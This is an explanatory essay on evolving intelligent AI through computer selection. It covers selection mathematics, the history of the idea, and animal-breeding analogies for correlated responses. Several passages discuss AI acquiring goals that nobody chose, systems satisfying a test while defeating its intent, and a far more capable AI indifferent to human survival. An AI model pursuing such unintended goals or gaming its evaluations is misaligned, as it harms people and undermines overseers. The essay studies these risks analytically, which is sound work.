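# Evolving very intelligent AI by selection on computers, and the risk of unintended goals

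## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial evolution is a way of building computer programs without designing them in detail. A developer tests a population of candidate programs, copies those that score well, alters the copies and repeats the process. Natural selection works in broadly the same way, and it produced the human brain. Several philosophers and computer scientists have therefore argued that a developer with enough computing power could use artificial evolution to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) at or above the human level.

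One worry is that this method could produce AI with goals nobody wanted. The developer chooses the test, and the procedure keeps whatever scores well on it. If a high-scoring system also has goals of its own, those goals get copied too. Speed makes the worry more pressing. A computer may finish a generation in minutes, whereas a programme to breed people for intelligence, besides being cruel, would need a couple of decades or more for each generation, which would give critics a long time to notice where it was heading.

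### The terms, in a tomato field

Most of the vocabulary comes from biology, and plant breeding illustrates nearly all of it. Suppose a breeder wants tomatoes that people enjoy eating, and sows a thousand seeds. The differences among the plants are the *variation*. (Among AI systems, differences may come from random change, from recombining parts of two parents, or from deliberate redesign.) Seeds from a plant with large fruit tend to grow into plants with large fruit. This is *heredity*, the passing of traits from a candidate (here, a plant) to its copies. At harvest the breeder keeps seed from the best fifty plants and composts the rest. This is *selection*, which means copying some candidates into the next round and dropping others, according to their scores. One full round of variation, testing and selection is a *generation*. Selection affects the next generation only if the candidates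 differ and pass on their traits.

The breeder also needs a rule for deciding which plants are best. Tasting fruit from a thousand plants is slow, so the breeder weighs it instead. Weight is then the *fitness function*, the rule that scores each candidate for selection. The *intended aim* is fruit that is pleasant to eat, and weight is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that aim. Selection acts only on the proxy, so if heavier tomatoes also happen to hold more water, the flavour will weaken over the generations. Biologists call this a *correlated response*, a change in a trait nobody selected for, caused by its link to a trait that was selected.

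A *learned goal* is an outcome that a system itself pursues, and it may differ from what the fitness function rewarded. The field contains no example of one, because a tomato has no purposes.

*Gradient descent*, the method behind most current AI, has no real counterpart in plant breeding. An AI model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts these parameters in the direction calculated to reduce the model's error. A breeder with an equivalent power could work out from one disappointing tomato how a slight change to each gene would alter the fruit, then adjust all of that plant's genes at once. Selection requires only scores, so it can be used even when nobody can calculate which changes would help. When that calculation is possible, selection is usually wasteful by comparison.

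The breeder pays for all this in land and summers, while the developer pays in arithmetic. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers, and *FLOP/s* is the number done per second. To a first approximation,

total cost = generations × candidates per generation × FLOP per test.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes the fitness function, which tests each candidate, as typically the component of an evolutionary algorithm that requires the most computation. Testing ten thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations, at 10^12 FLOP per test, takes 10^19 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would finish in under three hours. If each test required a million times more computation, the same machine would need about 300 years.

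### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the argument can take the following form.

1. Selection once produced human intelligence, without anyone designing it.
2. Computers can run generations of selection far faster than living things can breed.
3. To use selection, a developer needs a test that scores candidates and the computing power to run it, but does not need to understand how minds work.
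4. A test of performance does not fix the goals of the systems that pass it.
5. A developer could therefore obtain, fairly quickly, a highly capable system that pursues something nobody chose.

Steps 1 and 3 are about feasibility, step 2 is about speed and step 4 is about goals. Any one of the steps can be wrong even if the others are right, and the consequences depend on which one is wrong.

Nobody in this debate seriously doubts that evolution produced human intelligence, but it is less clear what this implies about the feasibility of evolving very intelligent AI on computers. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved whether or not it did. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

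One difficulty with step 3 is that the developer must write a test that generally intelligent programs pass and programs relying on a narrow trick fail. Selecting on a collection of chess problems, for example, will mostly produce programs that can only play chess. Natural selection worked without a definition of intelligence because it selected for survival and reproduction in an entire physical world. Writing a good enough test may require much of the understanding of minds that step 3 treats as unnecessary. If so, even unlimited computing power would quickly produce specialized programs but nothing resembling a general mind.

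The speed of selection also depends on how long each test takes. Checking a program's answer to a coding puzzle can take seconds, but testing whether a system can manage a company well for a year takes a year, unless a simulation can replace the company. The test's accuracy then depends on the quality of the simulation. If selection were slow but the argument's other assumptions held, it could still produce a capable system with unwanted goals, but people could study each generation before allowing the next.

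The case for step 4 starts from the fact that a test measures only how a system behaves during the test. Two systems with different goals can behave identically under those conditions. A system that aims at true answers and one that aims at high marks will earn the same score as long as the marker makes no mistakes. A score can also convey only limited information. Turing (1950) observed, in the paper that introduced the "imitation game" as a test of machine intelligence, that a teacher who communicates only by reward and punishment can pass on no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. He proposed adding other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language, but a procedure that only keeps or discards candidates has no such channel.

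Step 4 could matter less than it appears to. The resulting system might have no goals in any useful sense. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats AI systems as having goals and preferences only as a working assumption, and concedes that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. He also thinks that developers could exert some control by selecting for certain kinds of action, so a varied enough test might considerably narrow the range of surviving goals. A more hopeful possibility comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If that is right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, very intelligent systems should turn out well whatever the test rewarded. The argument needs something close to David Hume's opposing view, that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any values. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but does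 not claim to be certain.

Step 5 is a claim about what could happen. It does not follow that the unchosen goal would be harmful. That conclusion requires a further premise about power. Chalmers supplies one with an example: if a system far more capable than people valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. The system is dangerous because it is both indifferent to people and far more capable than they are, so the example gives little reason to fear a system that people can easily switch off.

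The numbered steps also assume a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the fitness function and control copying. In an *ecosystem scenario*, by contrast, systems copy themselves and the environment selects among them.

### Where the idea came from

Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea of evolving machines to 1863, four years after *The Origin of Species*, when the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. Butler remarked that machinery was developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and suggested that people were creating their own successors. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn and might make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best suited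 to their surroundings would stay active longest. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so it can have had little influence on later work.

Turing turned the speculation into something like a method. According to the Genetic Programming Bibliography, his 1948 report lists a "genetical or evolutionary search" in which survival value is the criterion. In his 1950 paper, he estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program able to play the imitation game, provided they threw nothing away, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He drew an explicit parallel with evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

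He then added, "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages." His point was that an experimenter could work faster. Natural selection tests whether a trait is useful only as its bearers live and breed, whereas an experimenter can judge directly. The experimenter also does not have to rely on random mutation, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Turing did not present any of this as a danger. A few pages later, however, he noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is close to the starting point of step 4.

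The feasibility argument developed in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec set it out in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely rapidly, because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. An organism able to edit its own design could pass on what it had learned, as humans do through culture but not through genes. Farmer and Belin expected hardware with roughly the power of a human brain by about 2025, but thought it much harder to predict when suitable software would arrive. They expected people to shape the first artificial organisms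 and their "innate drives", after which the organisms themselves might take control of later designs. This is mostly an ecosystem scenario, with people acting as breeders at the start. Farmer and Belin thought the successors might far surpass their makers in wisdom if people shaped the first organisms well, but might be "cold and malevolent" if they did it badly.

Chalmers brought the argument into academic philosophy and added that artificial evolution is probably "extendible", meaning that it is a method of producing intelligence that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. A developer who has reached human level can improve the algorithm and keep it running. Biological reproduction, in Chalmers's view, is not obviously extendible, although genetic engineering might one day make it so. He regarded the question of values as "particularly worrying" for artificial evolution,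 because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. This reason applies best where the systems really were competing to reproduce, and is weaker where a developer copies them as a reward for solving problems.

Shulman and Bostrom then separated the claim that intelligence cannot be very hard to engineer from the claim that evolutionary algorithms in particular could produce it, and tested both against the evidence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the discussion to many more readers. It also added a general warning about goals: a powerful search may find a design that satisfies the formal criterion but defeats the intention behind it.

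The argument's comparison of fast selection on computers with a slow programme for breeding people has no clear origin, as no known early text makes it directly. The nearest precursor may be John W. Campbell's science fiction story "The Last Evolution" (1932), which Taylor and Dorin quote. One of its last surviving humans consoles himself that the machines will go on evolving, and says that flesh needs thousands of years for each step while machines leap ahead overnight. But Campbell was writing about natural evolution, with no breeder in charge. Farmer and Belin do discuss breeding, which they call "a comparatively weak tool" because its products stay close to naturally occurring forms, but there they contrast it with genetic engineering. The comparison seems to be a later combination of these ideas.

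Developers train most present AI by gradient descent because it calculates a correction for every parameter, whereas selection uses only a measure of how well each whole candidate did. People still discuss the argument for two reasons. First, developers have begun to run variation and selection on top of trained models, as in AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Second, step 4 applies to any training that rewards measured performance.

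In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat such systems as early signs of the shift that Farmer and Belin anticipated, and model it mathematically. In their model, an agent generates variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation. When the evaluation target is wrong, it also brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the agent's measured performance continues to improve.

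## How selection works as a computer procedure

Generating variants, testing them and keeping the best takes only a few lines of code. Most versions run through the same steps:

1. Start a population. The developer creates a set of candidates, either at random or from an existing system.
2. Vary the candidates. The program changes parts of each one at random (mutation), or builds a new one from parts of two others (crossover).
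3. Score each candidate with the fitness function.
4. Choose parents. The simplest rule takes the top scorers. Other rules hold a lottery in which a higher score brings a better chance.
5. Copy the parents to fill the next population, and delete the rest.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when a candidate scores well enough or the computing budget runs out.

The same loop works for very different kinds of candidate, provided the developer supplies an *encoding*, a way of writing a candidate as a string of symbols or numbers that a computer can copy and alter. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists the encoding as one of three key components, along with the fitness function and the method of reproduction. The simplest encodings describe every part of the candidate separately, so a system with a billion parts needs a billion entries. DNA is more like a set of instructions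 for growing a body, and Hannun argues that artificial evolution will probably need similarly indirect encodings to produce anything as complex as an intelligent system.

### What can evolve

The most obvious things to evolve are the parameters of a neural network. Mutation then means adding a small random amount to each parameter. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose controller has evolved, perhaps in this way.

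Selection can also act on a network's design, such as the number of layers and the connections between them, while another method sets the parameters. Researchers have tried this for decades, but Hannun judged in 2021 that the results were mixed and that few practitioners had adopted them.

In genetic programming, the candidates are programs, and mutation and crossover alter their code. Lehman mentions a credit-scoring formula produced this way. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes Avida, a research platform in which programs contain the instructions for copying themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody has to pick the parents, because the programs that copy themselves fastest become the most common. Avida is therefore a small version of the ecosystem scenario.

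Finally, a developer can evolve a learning rule, the formula by which a system adjusts itself in response to experience. Each candidate then has to learn before the developer can score it, much as Turing wanted to teach each child machine before judging it, so every test takes more computation. Hannun would let the mutation method, the encoding and even the fitness function evolve along with the candidates.

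### A string of twenty ones

A toy problem shows why selection is powerful. The target is a string of 20 ones, and a candidate is any string of 20 digits, each either zero or one. A candidate's score is the number of ones it contains.

There are 2^20 possible strings, or 1,048,576. Someone who guesses at random will need about a million guesses on average, or about half that if they never repeat a guess.

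The simplest form of selection uses a population of one. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) describes the standard version. The program starts with a random string of ones and zeros and makes a copy, with a 1 in 20 chance of flipping each digit. If the copy has at least as many ones as its parent, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the program discards the copy and tries again.

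*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) explains why this is fast. Suppose that s of the n digits are wrong. A copy improves if it flips one wrong digit and leaves the others alone. The probability of this is s × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. When n is 20 and ten digits are wrong, about one copy in five improves in this way. When only one digit is wrong, fixing it takes about 53 copies on average. Adding the waiting times for each stage, from ten wrong digits down to one, gives a total of about 155 copies. The last three digits account for nearly two-thirds of that total.

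For long strings, the total is roughly e × n × ln n, which for 20 digits comes to 163. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a more precise formula:

expected trials ≈ en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978

This gives about 130 trials, roughly 8,000 times fewer than random guessing. The gap widens quickly as the string gets longer. For a string of 40 ones, random guessing takes about a trillion trials and selection about 330.

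Suppose that only the score changes, so that a complete string of ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0. All the incomplete strings now tie, so each copy replaces its parent whether or not it is closer to the target, and the search wanders. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Benjamin Doerr, 2020) cites a proof that the expected number of trials is then about 2^n/(1 − 1/e), which is 1.66 million for 20 digits. That is worse than guessing at random, because more than a third of the copies are identical to their parents and test nothing new. A cleverer algorithm would not help much. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Carola Doerr, 2018) explains that a wrong guess on this problem rules out only the string guessed, so no method can average fewer than about 524,000 trials.

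Both versions used the same candidates, mutations and target. Selection was fast in the first because strings closer to the target scored higher, so the program could find and keep one improvement at a time.

Many real problems lie between the two. A score may rise steadily and then stop until several digits change together. With 20 digits, mutation flips one particular digit and no others about once in 53 copies, two particular digits about once in 1,000, and three about once in 19,000. A misleading score can be worse than an uninformative one. Suppose each zero earns a point, but the complete string of ones earns more than anything else. Selection will then lead to a string of zeros, from which the only improvement is to flip all 20 digits at once. The expected wait is about 20^20 trials, or 10^26.

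Evolving programs also seem to depend on partial successes. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* describes experiments in which self-replicating programs often evolved to perform complex logic functions that required many instructions to work together. The programs built on simpler functions that had evolved earlier, provided that selection favoured those as well. No particular intermediate function was essential. The first programs that could perform a complex function differed by only one or two mutations from parents that could not.

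Besides enough computing power, a developer needs a test that rewards intermediate stages that random changes can reach from one another. Natural evolution shows that at least one such path to human intelligence existed on Earth, but a developer would still have to work out how to write a test that creates another. The 20-digit problem is unusually easy because each digit contributes to the score independently. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr acknowledge that many practitioners dismiss theoretical results of this kind, partly because evolutionary algorithms are most useful on problems that nobody can analyse mathematically. The calculations show why selection can be fast, but not how long evolving a mind would take.

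### Why the average can fall

The program in the last example never replaces a string with a worse one, so its score cannot fall. In a larger population where every copy may mutate, the average score can fall even though selection favours the best candidates at every step. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, shows how.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation for a population made up of several types. Let z be any trait that can be measured, and let f be fitness, which here means the relative number of copies that a type leaves. Write f̄ for the average fitness. Then, from one generation to the next,

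change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ s_i (z′_i − z_i)

The first term is the effect of selection. It is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if the types that leave more copies also tend to have more of the trait. The second term is the effect of mutation. For each type i, z_i is the parents' value of the trait, z′_i is the average value among their copies, and s_i is the share of all copies that come from that type. The second term is therefore the average amount by which copies differ from their parents. (Animal breeders use a simpler relative of this equation, the breeder's equation.)

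The selection term depends only on whether the trait and fitness are correlated, whatever the reason, so it includes correlated responses such as the extra water in the heavier tomatoes. A learned goal would spread in the same way if it happened to be more common among high-scoring AI systems.

When the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. A variance is never negative, so without mutation, average fitness can only rise or stay the same. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. But without mutation, the population can never become fitter than its best original member.

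Mutation can make average fitness fall even when selection favors the better programs. Suppose half the programs in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone would raise the average by 0.5, to 2.5. But suppose mutation damages 40% of the copies made from the better programs, turning them into the worse kind. Three-quarters of all copies come from the better programs, and each damaged copy loses 2 points of fitness, so mutation lowers the average by 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.6. The average therefore falls from 2 to 1.9. If the same rates of copying and mutation continue, it settles at 1.8. If mutation damaged more than two-thirds of the better programs' copies, the better kind would eventually disappear.

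Strong mutation also affects which designs win. A design may score very well but stop working if anything in it changes, while another scores less well but tolerates most changes. Harris models the first as a tall, narrow peak and the second as a lower, broader one. With d traits free to vary, the average fitness that a population can sustain on a peak of height h is

h × (2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v)))^(d/2)

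where v is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the peak. Take two traits. A peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation can sustain an average of about 3.8. A peak half as high but ten times as wide as a mutation can sustain about 4.5, so the lower peak wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

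One remedy is to make mutations smaller or rarer, which slows exploration. Another is to copy the best candidate unaltered into each new generation. If the test is reliable, the best score then cannot fall, although the average still can.

In biology, the mutation term is usually negative because most random changes do harm. But if someone redesigns the candidates deliberately and usually improves them, the term is positive and adds to the effect of selection. Turing's experimenter would have this advantage. AI systems that design their own successors might have it too, but Harris points out that such successors could differ greatly from their parents after a single generation. Fisher's theorem would then not guarantee that fitness would rise.

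### Evolution strategies

A selection procedure that keeps the winners and deletes the rest makes no use of how badly the losers did. An *evolution strategy* uses every score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that maintains a single set of parameters, θ, for a neural network. In each generation, the program does the following:

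1. It makes N copies of the network and adds a different random perturbation, σε_i, to the parameters of each. The number σ sets the typical size of the perturbations.
2. It runs each copy on the task and records the score, F_i.
3. It multiplies each perturbation by its score, takes the average, and moves θ in the resulting direction.

As a formula,

θ_new = θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ F_i ε_i

where α sets the size of the step.

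Suppose there is a single parameter, θ, currently 0, and the score is 20 − (θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. The program doesn't have this formula and can only test values of θ. It tries +1 and −1, and gets scores of 16 and 4. Weighting each perturbation by its score and adding the results gives (16 × 1) + (4 × −1) = 12, and dividing by N = 2 gives 6. If α is 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.6, towards the best value. In this case 6 is exactly the slope of the score at 0, which the program found without calculus.

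Salimans and colleagues also tested perturbations in opposite pairs, as in this example, to reduce random error. They replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate the average.

Unlike ordinary selection, this method carries no candidate intact into the next generation. Each candidate influences the next generation in proportion to its score. In effect, the procedure maximises the average score of many slightly altered versions of a network rather than the score of a single network. It therefore tends to favour broad peaks over narrow ones, for much the same reason that strong mutation does.

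Evolution strategies are easy to spread across many computers. If all the computers generate their random numbers from the same known starting points, each can reconstruct the perturbations that the others tried, and they need to exchange only the scores. With 1,440 processors working in parallel, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. (Researchers have since applied evolution strategies to language models as well.)

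### Comparison with gradient descent

Carola Doerr distinguishes black-box problems, where the only way to learn anything is to test a candidate, from white-box problems, where the full description is available. Finding the string of 20 ones was a black-box problem. Anyone who could read the scoring rule would see that every digit should be a one and would need no trials.

Even in the black-box version, selection wastes much of the available information. A score between 0 and 20 can convey at most log2(21), or about 4.4, bits. Selection uses only whether a copy scored at least as well as its parent, which conveys at most one bit. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that someone who records all the scores and reasons about them can identify a hidden string of n digits from a number of random guesses proportional to n/log n. For long strings, this is far fewer than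 selection needs.

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial when the developer can calculate how the error depends on the parameters. The usual method, backpropagation, runs the network forwards to measure the error, then works backwards through it to find how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. The backward pass typically takes only a few times as much computation as the forward one. For a network with a million parameters, it yields a million slopes, one for each parameter, whereas a trial in an evolution strategy yields a single score.

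An evolution strategy can estimate the same slopes, but it needs many trials. In a space with a million dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001. Most of what each trial measures is therefore irrelevant, and the useful direction becomes clear only after averaging over many trials. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Zhang, Clune and Stanley measured how closely the strategy's estimates correlated with the gradients from ordinary training on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits for which the true gradient can be calculated. They used the results to predict how well the strategy would perform with populations of different sizes.

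Salimans and colleagues argue that the disadvantage depends on how many independent things the network has to get right, not simply on its size. They cite a theoretical result that, for general problems without smooth slopes, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But duplicating every input to a simple model doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder.

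Their own experiments show that the comparison can be close when gradients are difficult to estimate. On most of the Atari games they tried, the evolution strategy matched the final performance of A3C, a gradient-based method, but needed three to ten times as much game experience. It also avoided the backward pass and other calculations, which cut the computation by a factor of about three. With roughly equal total computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. These results are from 2017 and used networks that are small by current standards, but they show that selection can save calendar time even when it saves no computation, because the work divides easily among machines.

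Selection is well suited to games like these. The score may arrive only after thousands of actions, and the program cannot calculate how changing one action would have altered it. Gradient-based methods deal with this by trying random actions and making the successful ones more likely, and they can still use backpropagation inside the network. But the random error in their estimates tends to grow with the number of actions. In an evolution strategy, a longer episode does not by itself increase this error. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend evolution strategies for tasks where actions have lasting effects and there is no good way to estimate the value of each action as it happens.

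Selection is most clearly useful when candidates cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so there is no slope to follow. For example, a line of code cannot change by a thousandth, and a network cannot have 12.3 layers. If the developer also cannot work out in advance which changes would help, they have to search by testing candidates, and selection is one way to do that. Neither selection nor gradient descent can do much with a score that is the same for every partial success, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

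## What breeding animals and people can achieve, and how slowly

People have bred plants and animals for long enough to predict roughly how far one generation of selection will move a trait. The standard tool is the *breeder's equation*:

response = selection intensity × heritability × standard deviation

The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. Selection intensity is how far the chosen parents' average is above their generation's average, in standard deviations. It rises slowly as the breeder becomes stricter, from about 0.8 for keeping the best half to 1.75 for the best tenth and 2.67 for the best hundredth. *Heritability* is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on, from 0 to 1. If tomato plants differ in fruit weight only because some stand nearer the tap, the heritability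 is zero, and saving seed from the plants with the heaviest fruit won't make the next generation's fruit heavier.

Suppose the fruit in the tomato field averages 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 20 grams and a heritability of 0.3. Choosing the best fifty plants in a thousand gives a selection intensity of about 2.06, so the chosen plants' fruit averages 141 grams. Their offspring's fruit averages only about 112 grams, because the parents pass on just 30% of their advantage and the rest came from luck or good soil. The Price equation reduces to this calculation when offspring inherit a fixed fraction of their parents' advantage and nothing else changes.

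A second formula gives the size of a correlated response, such as the loss of flavour in heavier tomatoes:

correlated response in Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

X is the selected trait, Y is the other trait, i is the selection intensity on X, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. Each h is the square root of a trait's heritability. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise X also raise Y. Two traits can be correlated because one gene affects both, or because the genes for each lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together.

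Suppose sweetness also has a heritability of 0.3, and its genetic correlation with weight is −0.4. Selecting for weight as before then lowers sweetness by 2.06 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, each generation. If nothing else changed, after eight generations the average tomato would be less sweet than about 39 in 40 of the originals. A breeder can estimate a genetic correlation in advance from the records of related plants, but only for traits that somebody thought to measure.

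### Rats bred to run a maze

In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats for their ability to learn a maze. Hall (1951) describes the design in *The Genetics of Behavior*. Tryon started with 142 unselected rats, ran each one 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and counted how often it entered a blind alley. A mechanical device put the rats into the maze and an electric recorder counted their errors, so nobody's expectations could affect the handling or the scoring. Tryon then mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, and did the same with the dullest. After about seven generations the two strains' scores hardly overlapped. He continued to the eighteenth generation, but the strains moved almost no further apart.

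Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, advised experimenters to treat a maze score as a measure of behaviour in that particular maze, not of a general capacity to learn mazes. By that standard, his scores don't show that he had bred clever rats and stupid rats. The scores were very reliable, but a reliable test can still measure something narrower than the tester intended. When he compared separate sets of trials by the same rats, the reliability coefficient was 0.99 out of a possible 1. Rats that ran the maze again six to eight months later, after more than a third of a rat's lifetime, kept much the same ranking, with a correlation of about 0.8.

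The psychologist L. V. Searle retested the two strains on several other mazes and tasks in *The Organization of Hereditary Maze-Brightness and Maze-Dullness* (1949). The bright rats did better on some tasks, but the dull rats matched or beat them on others. The bright strain was strongly motivated by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, but less motivated to escape from water. The dull strain seemed afraid of the apparatus. Searle found no good evidence that the strains differed in learning ability as such. This fits Tryon's observation, reported by Hall, that the dull rats were more upset than the bright rats inside the maze but less upset outside it. Tryon may have selected in large part for appetite and for calmness around the apparatus.

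Hall's own breeding experiment had a more obvious side effect. He put 145 rats, one at a time, into a brightly lit enclosure for two minutes a day over 12 days, and counted the days on which each rat urinated or defecated, which he took as a sign of fear. He then bred a fearful strain and a fearless one. By the ninth generation the fearful rats averaged about 10 days out of 12, while the fearless rats averaged fewer than 2. Hall had not selected for fighting, but when he and a colleague later put pairs of rats in a cage together, 15 fearless rats started 326 attacks and 15 fearful rats started 68. The fearless rats also fought about twice as fiercely.

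But he had only one strain of each kind. In a small breeding population, some genes become common by chance, which geneticists call *drift*. Any trait those genes affect will then differ between two strains, whether or not it is connected to the selected trait. With a single pair of strains, he could not tell drift from a correlated response.

### Guppies with larger brains

Repeating the selection in separate populations deals with this problem, because chance is unlikely to push every population the same way. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how biologists in Sweden did this with guppies, which are small tropical fish. They started with three stocks of 75 breeding pairs and bred one line for larger brains and one for smaller brains from each stock, making six lines. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let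 each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and corrected for body length. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their size.

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between fish bred for larger brains and fish bred for smaller ones. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%. Because the two lines were bred in opposite directions, the large-brained fish gained only about half as much over their ancestors if both lines changed equally. More of the difference in brain size arose in the first two generations than in the next three.

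It is less clear whether the fish became more intelligent. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues found that large-brained females did better on a learning task. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, questioned whether the result showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later experiment tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size did not predict their learning strategies. The larger brains seem to have helped with some tasks, but these results don't establish a general rise in intelligence.

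Other traits changed too. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found that the large-brained fish had a more "proactive" personality, meaning that they tended to be bolder and less easily stressed. Males from the large-brained lines had more developed sexual traits. In the original experiment, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Brain size affected the survival of females living with a predator, but not of males, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Because there were three lines in each direction, these results are much stronger evidence of correlated responses than the fights between Hall's rats.

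### Hens that laid more eggs

Poultry breeders traditionally selected hens on their individual egg records. But laying hens often share cages, where a hen can raise her own count at the expense of the others by pecking them and taking their food. Breeders who pick the best layers from shared cages may therefore pick some bullies. They can't reject the bullies by testing hens in separate cages, because a hen kept alone has no others to attack.

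The geneticist William Muir housed related hens together, scored each cage as a whole, and kept or rejected each family as a group. He reported the results in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Differences in conditions from year to year may explain part of this steep change, because the unselected hens that Muir kept for comparison lived in cages of their own. Still, the result suggests that egg yield in a crowded cage depended heavily on how the hens treated each other, which individual records had left out.

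### Foxes bred for tameness

The most famous and most disputed correlated response was reported in silver foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed them for tameness alone, and some writers have since taken his experiment as a model for breeding friendly AI. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and chose those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. In the usual account, within about ten generations he had foxes that craved human attention and also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Many domestic animals are said to share these traits, so the experiment seemed to show that selecting for tameness also produces the others.

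Lord, Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them since the 1880s (*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, 2019). A promoter of the fur trade shipped 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928. The Canadian farmers had selected for unusual coats, including white markings. Photographs and records show that some of their foxes were friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears, decades before Belyaev began his experiment. His foxes probably became tame so quickly because the necessary genetic variants were already common among them.

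The changes in the foxes' appearance were also less striking than the usual story suggests. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy beyond the usual age were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Both populations descended from few animals, so drift could have produced even large differences. If the patches and floppy ears were genetically linked to tameness, the tamest foxes should have been more likely to have them, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing this. They also point out that Belyaev's team knew which traits they hoped to see and could have favoured them unintentionally.

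Skull measurements support part of this criticism. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found larger differences between wild and farmed foxes than between the tame and unselected farm populations, although the samples were small. On the other side, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues set too strict a standard for what counts as a trait of domestication. *The domestication of the larynx* adds that selection for tameness in wild-caught rats also brought unselected changes in behaviour and physiology. (Lord and colleagues note that those rats came from a population already living close to people.)

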